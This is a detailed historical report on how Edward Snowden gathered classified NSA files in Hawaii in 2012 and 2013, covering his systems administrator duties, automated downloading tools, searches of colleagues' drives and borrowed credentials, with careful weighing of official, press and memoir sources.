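# Edward Snowden's collection of NSA documents in Hawaii, 2012 to 2013

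## NSA Hawaii and the job of a systems administrator

Edward Snowden is an American computer specialist who worked for contractors of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. Between the summer of 2012 and May 2013, he copied a very large number of classified files at the agency's site in Hawaii and carried them out. He then flew to Hong Kong and met the journalists who would write about them. The first story appeared on June 5, 2013. US intelligence agencies estimated that he took about 1.5 million documents, a figure that others dispute. The most detailed official account of how he did it is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (the House review), which the committee finished in September 2016 and released with redactions that December.

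The committee concluded that none of his ways of gathering files took advanced computer skills. A good deal depended on the job he held.

### What a systems administrator does

A systems administrator installs, configures and maintains computers and servers for other users. The work includes creating accounts, loading updates, making backups and moving files when an office changes its equipment. An ordinary account does not allow most of this, so employers give administrators privileged access, which lets them do things ordinary users cannot, such as read other people's files or change settings. For example, an administrator usually needs access to a colleague's lost folder to restore it. In 2013 the NSA had roughly 1,000 administrators among a reported 40,000 employees, according to The Register (2013), and most of the administrators were contractors.

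An accident in June 2012 illustrates how far such rights can extend. Snowden was a contractor in a support office in Hawaii when he installed a patch (a small update meant to close a security hole) on classified servers that supported NSA field sites elsewhere. The servers crashed, and several sites lost network access.

The job also involved checking for secret documents stored in the wrong place. In his memoir, *Permanent Record*, Snowden (2019) describes software that constantly checked the agency's lower-security drives for "dirty words", meaning labels on documents too secret to be there. When the software found one, it alerted him, and he had to open the file to rule out a false alarm before removing it. He writes that he found a report on NSA surveillance this way, which perhaps a few dozen people had permission to read, after somebody in the inspector general's office left a draft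 on the wrong system.

How much of the collection depended on these privileges is disputed. In August 2013 NBC, citing unnamed sources, reported that an administrator like Snowden could look at any file he wanted and that the agency hardly audited what he did. Marcy Wheeler quotes the report in emptywheel's *As with Manning Leak, Snowden Leak Reveals DOD Doesn't Protect Security* (2013). Lonny Anderson, then the NSA's director of technology, gave a different account under his own name that December, in an interview with Wittes and Chesney (2013) for *Lawfare Podcast Episode #54*. Shane Harris of Foreign Policy covered the interview in a story that also ran as SBS's *Comment*. Anderson said that Snowden had access to "the lion's share" of what he took through his ordinary clearance, Top Secret with access to sensitive compartmented information (TS/SCI), which thousands of NSA staff held. By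 Anderson's account, privileged access added a small portion of the documents and the ability to take data off the network, which normal users did not have.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Snowden could have had the power to open any file and seldom used it. Where they differ, Anderson's deserves more weight. He knew the findings of the internal investigation, and his version reflected badly on the agency because it implied that thousands of other people could have read much the same material.

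### Networks, files and machines

Snowden took the documents from two networks, NSANet and JWICS. NSANet is the NSA's internal classified network. JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, is the Top Secret network shared by US intelligence agencies and the military. The House review expands the acronym differently, seemingly in error. Both networks are separate from the public internet, so a person can't email a file home and has to find a way to carry it out.

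Much of the material on such a network looks like the contents of an office intranet, with web pages and shared folders. NSA Hawaii kept files on servers running SharePoint, a Microsoft product that stores documents and shares them through internal web pages. Its settings determine which users may open which folders.

Settings like these work only if the server can identify the user. Users can prove their identity with a public key infrastructure (PKI) certificate, a digital credential unlocked with a password. The certificate ties the user's name to a public key, a long number that anyone may see. The user keeps the matching private key, which is protected by the password. At log-on, the server sends a challenge, the user's machine answers it with the private key, and the server checks the answer against the public key. A correct answer proves only possession of the private key. Someone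 with a colleague's credential and password therefore gets the colleague's access, and the server records the colleague's name.

A thick client is an ordinary desktop computer with its own processor, memory and hard drive. A thin client is little more than a screen and a keyboard. It shows the user a virtual desktop, while a server elsewhere does the computing and stores the data, which lets an organisation apply the same security policy to everyone. In 2012 NSA Hawaii was partway through changing from thick clients to thin ones. Because it had recently bought a large number of desktops and wanted to avoid the cost of replacing them, it used some only to run virtual desktops. Snowden later used one of these machines, known as thin-on-thick workstations, to get files out.

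Removable media are storage devices that a person can unplug and carry away, such as USB drives and memory cards. They have legitimate uses on a classified network, since data sometimes has to move between unconnected systems. But they can also be used to take classified files out, so controlling who may use them, and on which machines, is one of the main safeguards against unauthorized removal.

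### The Kunia tunnel

Snowden first worked in Hawaii in a tunnel at Kunia, on the island of Oahu. The US Army and Navy built it between 1942 and 1944, for $23 million, as an aircraft plant that could survive another raid like the December 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor. According to Station HYPO's *Today NIOC Pacific Marks 45 Years of Service* (2025), a history of the Navy's code-breaking unit there, the tunnel became an Army-run field station in 1980, with naval cryptologists among its staff. The NSA later ran its regional operations centre from the tunnel.

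By the 2000s the agency wanted to leave its ageing facility. The Honolulu Advertiser reported in 2007 that the site had about 2,700 personnel and that a $318 million replacement was due to be completed in September 2010. The new building opened in January 2012, by which time the cost had risen to $358 million. The agency named it after Joseph Rochefort, who led the Pearl Harbor codebreakers before the Battle of Midway (NSA, 2012). In its announcement, the agency attributed the old centre's limitations to its age, location and structures, but said some work would continue there.

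That work included technical support. When Snowden arrived at the end of March 2012, most of the staff had already moved to the Rochefort Building, but he and the other support workers stayed in the tunnel. He was a field systems administrator, and according to the House Intelligence Committee, part of his job was to move large numbers of files between SharePoint servers so that other employees in Hawaii could use them. Anderson added that some of these transfers moved documents to a part of the network where the agency could tag them, which would make it easier to see who was reading and sharing what. One purpose of the tagging programme was to find out whether staff were copying documents improperly.

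Snowden describes a dull job with a good deal of freedom. He says he was the only employee of the Office of Information Sharing, considered the post a step down, and wrote scripts to automate the routine work so that he would have time for other things. *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* (2019), a long critical essay on the blog Electrospaces, collects the relevant passages.

The job was close to ideal for a man who meant to copy files in bulk, and Anderson called it "cover for action". Snowden's colleagues expected him to make large transfers, and the committee found that his copying set off no alert for abnormal traffic because such transfers were normal for his job.

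### His posts from 2009 to 2013

Snowden came to the NSA from the CIA, where he had been a telecommunications officer. The committee took most of its dates from a timeline the NSA compiled in 2014. The details on Japan come from the Electrospaces essay.

| Dates | Employer | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | Perot Systems | Hired as a contract systems administrator; the NSA approves his access on April 7 |
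| August 2009 to September 2010 | Perot Systems, then Dell, which bought it in 2009 | Systems administrator at an NSA site in Japan |
| December 2010 to August 2011 | Dell | Technical sales role on a CIA contract, with no clearance required |
| August 31, 2011 to January 11, 2012 | Dell | Leave of absence |
| End of March 2012 to March 2013 | Dell | Systems administrator at NSA Hawaii, in the Kunia tunnel |
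| Late March to May 2013 | Booz Allen Hamilton | Analyst at the NSA's Threat Operations Center in Hawaii |
| May 15, 2013 | Booz Allen Hamilton | Asks for two weeks' unpaid leave; flies to Hong Kong four days later |

Many accounts tie the whole collection to Booz Allen, Snowden's employer when the story broke. The Register, for example, reported that he was working there when he began collecting documents. Snowden encouraged this idea in June 2013, when he told a Hong Kong newspaper that he had taken the job for its access to lists of machines the NSA had hacked. The remark led to headlines such as Nextgov's *Snowden Went to Booz Allen to Steal Files* (2013).

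Snowden did most of the collecting in 2012, while he worked for Dell. The House committee dates the start of the mass downloads to July 12, 2012, more than eight months before he moved to Booz Allen. Reuters' *Snowden downloaded NSA secrets while working for Dell, sources say* (2013) had already cited unnamed officials who pointed to Dell, though they gave April 2012 as the start. In his memoir, Snowden writes that nearly all the documents he later gave to journalists reached him through a system he built in the Dell job. He had only about a month at his desk at Booz Allen, because he worked there for under two months and spent part of April on a training course in Maryland. The released text of the House review has no count of documents by month, so the public can't calculate what share he collected at Dell. He kept collecting at Booz Allen, and the committee says the new job gave him access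 to further documents, many of which he took.

Officials kept calling Snowden a systems administrator after June 2013, although his last job was as an analyst. The New York Times pointed this out that summer in a story that the South China Morning Post also ran, as *Edward Snowden's bland job title hid his real power*. Mother Jones (2013) noted that Snowden had called himself an "infrastructure analyst" in his first video interview. In *What Exactly Was Edward Snowden's Job?*, Wittes (2014) was still asking which account was right, because the NSA described him as an IT worker while Snowden described himself as an operative who picked targets.

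Internal NSA emails established the order of Snowden's jobs in 2016. The emails, on which VICE News based *Snowden Tried to Tell NSA About His Concerns*, show that he was a Dell systems administrator in August 2012 and was training as an analyst in April 2013. Wheeler drew the same conclusion from them in emptywheel's *How Did Booz Employee Analyst-Trainee Edward Snowden Get the Verizon 215 Order?* (2016). However, the emails do not support the grander account of his analyst job. An Army officer at the NSA remarked that the test Snowden had complained about was for junior analysts and newcomers.

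### How far to trust the sources

The House review is indispensable for understanding how Snowden collected the documents, but it has obvious weaknesses. To avoid disturbing a possible prosecution, the committee's staff did not interview Snowden or anyone the Justice Department had listed as a potential witness. They also did not interview his co-workers and supervisors, relying instead on intelligence officials who had read reports of interviews with those people. A remark by a colleague in the tunnel therefore reached the committee through an investigator's notes and an official's memory. In emptywheel's *Working Thread* (2016), a page-by-page commentary on the review, Wheeler repeatedly objects to this reliance on NSA lawyers and security officials. The government also blacked out passages in the pages on downloading and removal.

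The committee was not neutral either. In its statement on the release, the chairman, Devin Nunes, welcomed a fuller account of "Edward Snowden's crimes". The committee also probably got at least one date wrong. The review puts Snowden's visit to an NSA training officer in June 2012, but the officer's own account, in emails that VICE News obtained, puts it between April 5 and 12, 2013.

The committee's technical findings are better supported than its descriptions of Snowden's character. For the technical findings, it mainly cites an October 2014 NSA paper on the methods Snowden used, which drew on forensic work on the agency's systems. The paper is the NSA's account of its own failure, but it does not depend on what a co-worker remembered.

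The best-known attack on the review came from Barton Gellman, one of four journalists who received archives from Snowden. He wrote it for The Century Foundation in September 2016, when only the executive summary was public, and disclosed his own stake in the matter. Most of his objections concern Snowden's biography. The committee said that Snowden left Army training with shin splints, but Gellman had seen Army papers that recorded stress fractures in both legs. Gellman also gave the number and date of the high-school equivalency diploma that the committee said Snowden never obtained. In a footnote to the full review, the committee concedes that an associate of Snowden's claims to have seen the diploma records, but answers that Snowden himself wrote in 2006 that he had no diploma. Gellman also rejected the charge that Snowden had doctored a CIA performance evaluation. He described the incident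 as a harmless demonstration of a security flaw, made with a supervisor's permission.

Only two of Gellman's points concern the collection. He challenged the figure of 1.5 million documents because senior officials had admitted that they were guessing. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said they assumed Snowden took everything he could reach, and the NSA's director spoke of what he "may have downloaded". The objection is serious, and 1.5 million is best read as an official estimate of how many documents Snowden removed, not how many he read or passed on. Gellman also doubted that Snowden had stolen the answers to an NSA employment test. The full review claims that Snowden found them among files he had already taken by September 2012, which would be evidence of how widely he was collecting by then. Its source is a magazine interview with an NSA official, which is weak evidence. Gellman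 did not dispute the mass downloads, the searches of colleagues' drives or the charge that Snowden obtained their credentials by misleading them, all of which the summary mentioned. The download tools appear only in the full review, which was not yet public when Gellman wrote.

Press reports from 2013 are weaker evidence because they came early, relied mostly on anonymous officials, and vary in their details. Reuters dated the start of the downloading three months earlier than the House review did. Reuters later reported that as many as 25 colleagues might have given Snowden their passwords, and WNYC's *Snowden Reportedly Used Others' Login Info To Get Secret Data* repeated that figure. The House committee's version refers to "several" co-workers.

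Snowden's memoir has the opposite bias. He wrote it in Russia with US criminal charges outstanding, and he leaves out the scraping tools and his colleagues' credentials entirely, an omission the Electrospaces essay criticizes. The memoir is most useful where he admits something against his own interest, such as that he welcomed an official project as cover for collecting more. Snowden has not been tried, so no witness has faced cross-examination and no defence expert has examined the NSA's logs. The firmest facts are those on which Snowden and the committee agree despite their opposing biases: he worked in the tunnel as a SharePoint administrator, he was gathering files in bulk by the summer of 2012, and he did it under the cover of his ordinary duties.

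## Summer 2012: bulk downloads with automated tools

Snowden began his bulk collecting with wget, a free download program run by typed commands, and DownThemAll, a download add-on for the Firefox web browser. According to the House Intelligence Committee, both were already available on the NSA's classified networks, where administrators had legitimate uses for them. They can fetch large numbers of files over slow or unstable connections, which is useful at a site thousands of miles from headquarters.

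### Lists and links

When someone opens an internal web page, the browser sends the page's address to a server. The server checks whether that user may see the page and, if so, sends it back. A scraping tool makes the same request, but it saves the result and goes on to the next address without anyone clicking.

Snowden gave the two programs lists of addresses and sometimes wrote short scripts to produce the lists. If a website numbered its pages 1, 2, 3, a script could write out an address for each number. The download program then fetched the pages in order. Snowden did not have to read the pages or know what was on them.

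A crawler finds addresses itself by following links. It fetches a starting page, then the pages linked from it, then the pages linked from those, until it runs out of links or reaches a limit. The usual limit is depth, the number of links the crawler may follow from its starting point. Small changes in depth can greatly change the number of pages fetched. If every page has 20 links to pages the crawler has not yet seen, a depth of one brings in 20 new pages, a depth of two brings in 420, and a depth of three brings in 8,420.

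A crawler follows links, so it can find pages with unpredictable addresses but misses pages that nothing links to. A list of addresses built from a pattern can include those unlinked pages if their addresses fit, but counting through numbers also tends to collect junk, because some numbers don't match any page.

With either method, the server still checks the user's credentials, so a scraping tool collects only what its user could have opened by hand. Snowden could open a great deal. TIME reported in February 2014 that the NSA had "compartmented" relatively little of its material, meaning that it seldom restricted files to the people working on a particular subject. This agrees with Lonny Anderson's statement that an ordinary Top Secret clearance covered most of what Snowden took.

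### The "web crawler" story of February 2014

The New York Times first reported the use of automated tools on February 8, 2014, more than two years before the House committee finished its review. Unnamed intelligence officials told the newspaper that Snowden had used cheap and widely available "web crawler" software. According to TIME's summary of the story, he had apparently set it to look for particular subjects and chosen how deeply it should follow links.

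The officials did not name the program. One of them compared it to Googlebot, the crawler Google uses to find and index web pages, according to Scripps News' *Snowden used common low cost tool to access NSA files*. Redmondmag's *The Schwartz Report* (2014) pointed out that Snowden could have used the search engine built into SharePoint, a free crawler from the internet, or one he had made himself.

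The Times did mention wget, but as the tool of Chelsea Manning, the Army analyst who gave documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. A commenter in *NYT vs wget*, a discussion on the Boing Boing forum, pointed this out and added that wget can itself work as a crawler. A forum comment is weak evidence about the case, but the technical point is correct, since wget can either work through a list or follow links. This removes most of the apparent conflict between the newspaper and the committee, because an official could reasonably have described wget to a reporter as a web crawler. The government also blacked out passages immediately after the committee's description of the tools, and these may cover link-following.

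The accounts are harder to reconcile on how selective Snowden was. Officials cited by the Times said he searched for chosen subjects. The House Intelligence Committee wrote that he downloaded "all information" from internal NSA networks and from classified web pages of other intelligence agencies. That can't be literally true, and the committee presumably meant everything at the addresses on his lists.

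The committee's version is still the better supported for this first stage. It is based on the NSA's technical paper, which the agency wrote eight months after the Times story. A footnote in the review also supports it. According to the footnote, Snowden downloaded 374,000 blank documents from an Army system for processing intelligence messages. Nobody choosing files by subject would want those, but a program working through addresses in bulk could easily collect them. He may also have run narrower searches at other times or on other sites.

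The second disagreement is about how unusual the software was. Investigators told the Times that such programs were rare on NSA systems and should have been a warning, according to Fox News' *Investigators reportedly believe NSA should have detected Snowden*. The committee described the tools as available for legitimate work. Both statements can be true, because administrators were a small minority of the agency's staff, and a program they had good reason to use could still be rare. Nobody in Hawaii appears to have been looking for such programs, since the site lacked monitoring software that the agency used at headquarters.

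Snowden responded to the story by accusing officials of leaking classified information to discredit him. In the statement, as quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Snowden Used Cheap Software to Take NSA Docs* (2014), he did not deny using a crawler. In a video appearance in August 2019, he said that he "wrote some scrapers", according to the Electrospaces essay *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record*.

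### Heartbeat

In his memoir, Snowden describes an official project that did much the same work as the scraping tools. It grew out of what he calls "readboards", internal bulletin boards where each NSA site posted news and updates. He read them and began saving copies of whatever interested him, until he received a complaint about exceeding his storage quota. He then decided to share the collection with his colleagues, which gave him a reason to have it. With his boss's approval, he says, he built an automated readboard he called Heartbeat, which constantly looked for new documents on NSANet, on JWICS and on the networks of the CIA and the FBI.

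Heartbeat copied whole documents, not just the titles and short descriptions that an ordinary news reader gathers. According to the *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record*, the justification was that staff in Hawaii would still have the information they needed if a power failure or cyberattack cut the fibre-optic cable to headquarters.

Heartbeat stored everything on one of Snowden's servers and filtered documents by clearance level, so that colleagues would see only what they were entitled to see. Such a filter does little to protect documents from the server's administrator. On the original websites, each server controlled access to its own files, but the protection of Heartbeat's copies depended on Snowden.

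Most of this is compatible with the official account. According to the House Intelligence Committee, a fellow administrator noticed at some point in 2012 that Snowden's personal network drive held far more than most employees' drives and asked what he was doing. The government blacked out part of his answer, but he described a task for NSA networks that was consistent with his job. This may well be the storage complaint in the memoir, and the two versions come from sources with opposite interests. In both accounts, he also copied from other agencies' sites. A service that copies whole documents from many websites needs a program to fetch them, and either Wget or the scrapers that Snowden later said he wrote would have suited the purpose.

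However, the committee's released text does not mention Heartbeat or any approval from a boss. The Electrospaces essay points out that the redactions make it impossible to tell whether the committee knew that the scraping was part of an authorized project. For now, the claim of approval depends on Snowden's word, and he had an obvious interest in presenting this stage as authorized. It is also unclear whether the July 2012 downloads were part of Heartbeat or the private hoarding that came before it.

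If his boss did approve Heartbeat, the committee's description of the July downloads as unauthorized seems too simple. The committee concedes in a footnote that a systems administrator had authority to move large quantities of data around the network, but objects that Snowden had no authority to remove data from the network in order to disclose it. An approved bulletin service would not have given him that authority, but it did give him an innocent explanation for a great deal of copying. Snowden says other administrators grew used to seeing Heartbeat in their logs.

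### When the downloading began

Officials have given three different starting dates, all in 2012. Reuters reported an April date, and the House committee gave July 12. The Department of Defense Inspector General, whose office audited the NSA's security reforms in 2016, wrote that Snowden "exfiltrated" about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013.

The last two dates almost certainly mark different acts. To exfiltrate data is to take it out of a system, while downloading can simply mean moving it from one place on the network to another. The committee's chronology leaves room for a gap between the two. Snowden first saved his files on his network drive, and only in late August did he request the desktop computer that he later used to get them out. Mass copying from July and removal from August would fit both documents. (The Electrospaces essay gives the committee's date as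 around August 1, but the released review has July 12.)

The April date is less certain because Reuters' sources spoke only two months into the investigation. They apparently had particular documents in mind, though. Some of the April material concerned the NSA's collection of internet traffic from fibre-optic cables, including undersea cables, according to the fuller text of the story in iTnews' *Snowden downloaded NSA secrets while working for Dell*.

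Snowden had arrived in Hawaii only at the end of March. In his memoir he insists that his search for abuses began with reading documents, not copying them, and he describes saving items from the readboards before he automated anything. He therefore probably began downloading individual documents in April and copying by machine in July. But the committee does not mention any downloads in April, and the July date it gives comes from a later stage of the investigation. It's also possible that Reuters' sources were wrong.

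### What the document counts measure

The figure of 1.7 million files dates from the same weeks as the web-crawler story, and news outlets disagreed about what it counted. TIME wrote that Snowden "accessed" the files, FCW's *NSA cybersecurity issues echo scathing Hill report* (2014) that he "copied" them, and Redmondmag that he "took" them. The difference matters because someone can open a file without saving it to a memory card, or copy a million files from one server to another and leave with only some of them.

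Officials were also much less sure of their numbers than the figure suggests. In June 2013, one official told reporters that investigators knew how many documents Snowden had downloaded and from which server, according to *Snowden smuggled out data on thumb drive, officials say* (Dilanian, Serrano and Memoli, 2013). But by December, investigators had concluded that they might never know everything he had extracted, partly because he had hidden some of his activity, according to WGBH (2013), which was summarising another New York Times story. BusinessTech similarly reported that the government had a good idea of what Snowden could have reached but was not sure which files, or how many, he had downloaded.

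The later figure of 1.5 million is more clearly defined. It covers only documents that officials believe Snowden removed, and it excludes the 374,000 blank Army documents. Excluding the blanks does not explain the drop from 1.7 million, because adding them back gives nearly 1.9 million. No public account explains how officials arrived at the lower figure.

The word "removed" is also ambiguous. In its footnote on Snowden's authority, the committee treats removing data from the network as a step before transferring it to removable media. In that sense, a file that reached the hard drive of Snowden's desktop computer had already been removed from the network, though it was still inside the tunnel. The inspector general's word, "exfiltrated", suggests that the files went further, but his report gives the figure in a single sentence with no explanation of how it was calculated. Snowden says that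 he sorted the files before taking them out and meant to discard those that were irrelevant or contained legitimate secrets. If he did so, he carried out fewer documents than he had copied.

The number of documents he handed over is even less certain. Cryptome (2013), a website that archives government documents and kept a tally of the published files, noted a claim by the journalist Glenn Greenwald in September 2014 that he had "hundreds of thousands" of documents. Cryptome is a weak source, and the phrase is vague, but it suggests a number well below 1.5 million. The House Intelligence Committee acknowledged that it was unclear which documents others had obtained. For its damage assessment, the intelligence community divided the documents into three groups. The first contained the published documents, and the second contained unpublished documents that, judging by the forensic evidence,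 Snowden would have collected along with the published ones. The government blacked out the definition of the third.

By August 19, 2016, news outlets had published or referred to less than 0.1 per cent of the total, or fewer than 1,500 documents.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 million | Files that Snowden accessed or copied, depending on the outlet | TIME, FCW |
| About 1.5 million | Documents that officials believe he removed from NSANet and JWICS | House Intelligence Committee, Department of Defense Inspector General |
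| 374,000 | Blank Army documents that he downloaded, not part of the 1.5 million | House Intelligence Committee |
| "Hundreds of thousands" | Documents that Greenwald said he had | Cryptome |
| Fewer than 1,500 | Documents that the press had published or referred to by August 2016 | Calculated from the House Intelligence Committee |

These counts are also of documents, not pages. A defence official told Congress that the 1.5 million documents would make a stack more than three miles high if printed, which comes to about 3.2 millimetres per document, or roughly 30 sheets of ordinary paper. Some tallies of published material count pages, so comparing them directly with the 1.5 million makes the published share look larger than it is.

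### The rate of collection

The mass downloads began on July 12, 2012, 307 days before Snowden asked for leave from Booz Allen on May 15, 2013. Spread evenly over that period, 1.5 million documents come to about 4,900 a day.

Downloading 4,900 documents by hand would have been impractical, taking about 41 hours at 30 seconds each. The official told the Times, in remarks quoted by Fox News, that investigators did not believe "an individual sitting at a machine" had downloaded so much in sequence.

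A program that fetched one document per second would finish the daily quota in about 80 minutes and collect all 1.5 million documents in about 17 days of continuous running. Large files on a slow connection would take longer, but there was plenty of time.

The true pattern was certainly less even than the average. Snowden was away from Hawaii for part of April 2013, and some of the documents came from colleagues' drives, not from web pages. The released text has no daily totals, so he may have downloaded the files in a few large bursts or more steadily. He didn't need unusual speed, since a common program running for an hour and a half a day could have collected everything in ten months.

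## Colleagues' drives and credentials

The scraping tools could fetch only what Snowden's own account could open. According to the House Intelligence Committee, he next searched other employees' personal network drives and persuaded several co-workers to lend him their credentials. He needed his administrator rights to search the drives, and the borrowed credentials gave him access to material that those rights apparently did not cover.

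### Personal network drives

A personal network drive is storage on a shared server reserved for one employee. It looks like an ordinary disk on that person's computer, and people use it for drafts, notes and copies of documents they want to keep. The server keeps a list of who has permission to use each folder and checks it whenever someone tries to open a file. On a personal drive, the list usually includes the owner and few others.

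Administrators can usually get past the list, since they could not restore or move people's files if every owner could lock them out. On a Windows server, for example, an administrator can normally take ownership of a folder and rewrite its permissions, and an account with backup rights can read files even if the list does not grant it access. Encryption keeps an administrator out only if he cannot get the key. The committee wrote that Snowden used his "systems administrator privileges" but did not explain in the released text which ones he used.

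Under US rules on classified information, a person must have the right clearance and also a work reason to see a particular document, which is called "need to know". An administrator moving a colleague's folder has a reason to handle the files, but seldom a reason to read them. Software can check whether an account has permission to open a folder, but not why the person wants to open it. Snowden was doing his job when he opened a misplaced document that the "dirty word" software had flagged, but the server would have handled the request in the same way if he had opened it out of curiosity.

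The House Intelligence Committee judged the searches by much the same standard. It wrote that they exceeded the access Snowden needed for his job, though the released text cites no particular rule against them. In its own extracts from the review, the committee also stressed that he lacked the owners' permission and copied anything he found interesting. The copying makes the searches very hard to defend as system maintenance.

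Snowden's copying from colleagues' drives was more selective than his bulk downloads, which had swept up hundreds of thousands of blank documents. A colleague's drive may have been a good place to look because its owner had already picked out what was worth keeping. Some of those files could have come from restricted websites that Snowden could not have accessed. Once a colleague had saved a file, the website's access controls did not protect that copy.

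Some of the drives belonged to people who were deciding on a job Snowden had applied for. On those he looked for human resources files and documents about hiring and promotion, which had nothing to do with surveillance. The committee does not name the job in that passage, but it was probably a post in Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit, because the released text describes no other application for an agency post in Hawaii. Snowden took the unit's test in September 2012. The unit offered him a salary of about $70,000, but he thought he should get nearly $120,000 and did not take the job. If this was the post, he probably searched those drives in the second half of 2012.

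The government blacked out the number of people whose drives Snowden searched. The review's executive summary accuses him of infringing the privacy of "thousands" of employees and contractors, but this does not mean he searched thousands of drives, because the same passage also covers the personal details he removed, and a single staff list could contain thousands of names.

All the evidence for the drive searches comes from the NSA. The committee cites the agency's 2014 paper on Snowden's methods, an interview with one of its security officials, and a March 2016 document on the number of drives he searched. The 2016 document suggests that investigators had records good enough to count the drives, or at least to set a minimum.

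### The NSA memo of February 10, 2014

The best evidence on borrowed credentials is a short memo, *Congressional Notification* (Bauman, 2014). In it, Ethan Bauman, the NSA's director of legislative affairs, told the staff of the House Judiciary Committee that a civilian NSA employee had resigned. NBC News obtained the memo, and TIME's *NSA Memo Says Snowden Tricked Colleague to Get Password* called it the most detailed public account up to then of how Snowden had got into the agency's files.

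According to Bauman, the civilian let Snowden use his PKI certificate to reach classified information on NSANet, although he knew Snowden had been refused that access. The civilian also typed the certificate's password at Snowden's terminal at Snowden's request. Snowden captured the password without the civilian's knowledge, which gave Snowden "even greater access to classified information".

The captured password unlocked the private key behind the certificate. While only the civilian knew the password, he had some control, because Snowden needed him to come over and type it. Once Snowden knew the password, he could log on as the civilian whenever he liked, provided he still had the key.

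Bauman's remark about greater access therefore implies that Snowden had kept a usable copy of the credential or could get it again. That would have been easy if the credential was a file on Snowden's machine, and harder if it was on a card that the civilian took with him. Bauman did not explain how Snowden kept or regained the credential, or how he captured the password. Snowden could have used software that records keystrokes or watched the civilian type.

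In *NSA: Co-worker Provided a Digital Key to Snowden* (2014), an Associated Press story about the memo, Braun wrote that Snowden had previously been denied access to the network. That can't be right, because he administered servers on it. He lacked access only to certain information on NSANet.

So Snowden could not easily reach everything with his own account and privileges. This counts against the NBC report of August 2013 that an administrator like him could look at any file he wanted. According to The Register, NBC's sources also said that his administrator account let him log in as other users, including some with higher clearances. If that had worked everywhere, he would have had little reason to bring a colleague to his desk. Most likely, his rights covered the machines his office ran, while other servers required a PKI certificate, and being an administrator in Hawaii did not give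 him other people's private keys.

The memo's claim that the civilian let Snowden use the certificate is probably true. He admitted it to FBI agents on June 18, 2013, thirteen days after the first news story, and people seldom invent an admission that can cost them their career. The claim that Snowden captured his password is less well supported. The civilian did not know about the capture, so he can't have been the source. Investigators must have found traces of it on a computer or inferred it from later log-ons, but Bauman did not say which.

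The NSA first suspended the civilian's access to sensitive compartmented information. On November 20, 2013, it revoked his clearance and told him that it proposed to dismiss him. He did not appeal, and he resigned on January 10, 2014. In August 2013, the agency had barred an active-duty service member and a contractor from its information and buildings, leaving any further discipline to their employers. Bauman wrote in the memo that these two were "implicated" but did not say what they had done. They may also have lent credentials.

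The memo dates the admission and the punishments but not the loan of the certificate, which could have happened while Snowden worked for Dell or after he moved to Booz Allen. Braun noted that it was also unclear how much Snowden had collected before he used the password. The House committee describes the borrowing after the scraping, which may mean it happened in the second half of 2012 or later, but the committee organized that part of its review by method and gave few dates.

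### How many colleagues?

Three months before the memo, Mark Hosenball and Warren Strobel of Reuters had reported that Snowden used passwords from colleagues in Hawaii. A blogger who writes as Dissent summarized the Reuters story in *Snowden persuaded other NSA workers to give up passwords* (2013) and called this social engineering, which means getting into a system by manipulating people rather than breaking the software. BusinessTech reprinted more of the story in *Snowden had help accessing NSA material* (2013).

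The story combined claims from two unnamed sources. One, described as close to several government investigations, said that "a handful" of agency employees had given Snowden their log-in details and that the NSA had identified and questioned them and removed them from their assignments. The other said that Snowden "may have persuaded" between 20 and 25 colleagues to hand over passwords by telling them he needed the passwords for his work as a systems administrator. The larger number got most of the attention, though it came from one source, who said only that it "may" have happened.

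The story's dates are also a problem. In it, Snowden worked at the Hawaii site for about a month in the spring of 2013. That roughly matches his time on site for Booz Allen, but he had been in Hawaii since March 2012. By the spring of 2013 he was an analyst, so the excuse about systems administration makes more sense in the Dell period. Either the sources confused the two jobs, or Snowden was still using his old job as a pretext.

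On January 23, 2014, Snowden answered questions from the public on a website run by his supporters. A retired Army officer asked whether he had considered his co-workers' privacy while stealing their passwords. Snowden replied that the Reuters report was "simply wrong" and added, "I never stole any passwords, nor did I trick an army of co-workers." It was the shortest answer of the session, according to Hamann's *Snowden live chat* (2014). The officer had called it stealing, but Reuters had not directly accused Snowden of that, according to ABC News' *Edward Snowden Denies 'Stealing' NSA Co-Workers' Passwords* (2014).

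Snowden's answer did not say that he had never used another person's credentials, and someone who had tricked three colleagues could truthfully deny tricking an army of them. His flat denial of stealing is harder to reconcile with the memo, which Bauman sent 18 days later. Capturing a password without its owner's knowledge is stealing in the ordinary sense, so if the NSA is right about the capture, Snowden's statement was false.

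The memo should carry more weight than the denial. It has a named author, and the civilian's admission came seven months before Snowden spoke, so the agency can't have produced it to rebut him. But the public has only the NSA's summary of that admission. The civilian hasn't been publicly named, and nobody has published the evidence for the capture. When the full House review appeared in December 2016, Snowden dismissed it as "rifled with obvious falsehoods". The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is "Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods"* (2016) describes his specific replies about Russia and his behaviour at work, but none about the credentials.

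The House committee's reference to "several" co-workers rests on an NSA briefing to committee staff on July 22, 2013, about seven weeks after the first story. For the colleague who resigned, the committee cites Bauman's memo. The review is therefore not an independent check on the NSA, but it does show that, well before Reuters published anything, the agency told Congress that more than one colleague had lent credentials.

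The smaller numbers are reasonably consistent. Bauman's three people could be the "several" of the briefing and the "handful" of the first Reuters source, although only one of the three was an agency employee. The figure of 20 to 25 is an outlier. Bauman was reporting how the NSA had assigned accountability eight months into the investigation, and he listed only three people. The agency treated sharing a certificate as a breach in itself, so it would have had grounds to act against 20 others. It may have let some of them off quietly, and it had an interest in a low number. Still, one colleague's involvement is well documented and that of a few others is likely, but the claim of 20 or more needs better evidence than a single anonymous source.

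The committee called these colleagues "unwitting", which is also too generous to the civilian. He knew he was helping Snowden see things the agency had refused to show him, even if he did not know that Snowden would keep his password or leak documents. Steven Aftergood, a secrecy expert at the Federation of American Scientists, gave Reuters a plausible reason why people might do this. He said that in the classified world anyone with a clearance counts as an insider, especially after a polygraph, and colleagues presume that insiders are trustworthy. An administrator's request for help with a log-on would also have seemed natural, and typing a password at someone else's terminal feels much safer than writing it down for him.

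### What a borrowed log-on does to access limits and audit records

Access limits apply to a credential, whoever uses it, so each one a colleague lent Snowden let him open any files that the colleague could open and he could not. An ordinary Top Secret clearance at the NSA already opened most of what he took, but even one borrowed credential could matter a good deal, because any extra material it opened was material the agency had kept from him.

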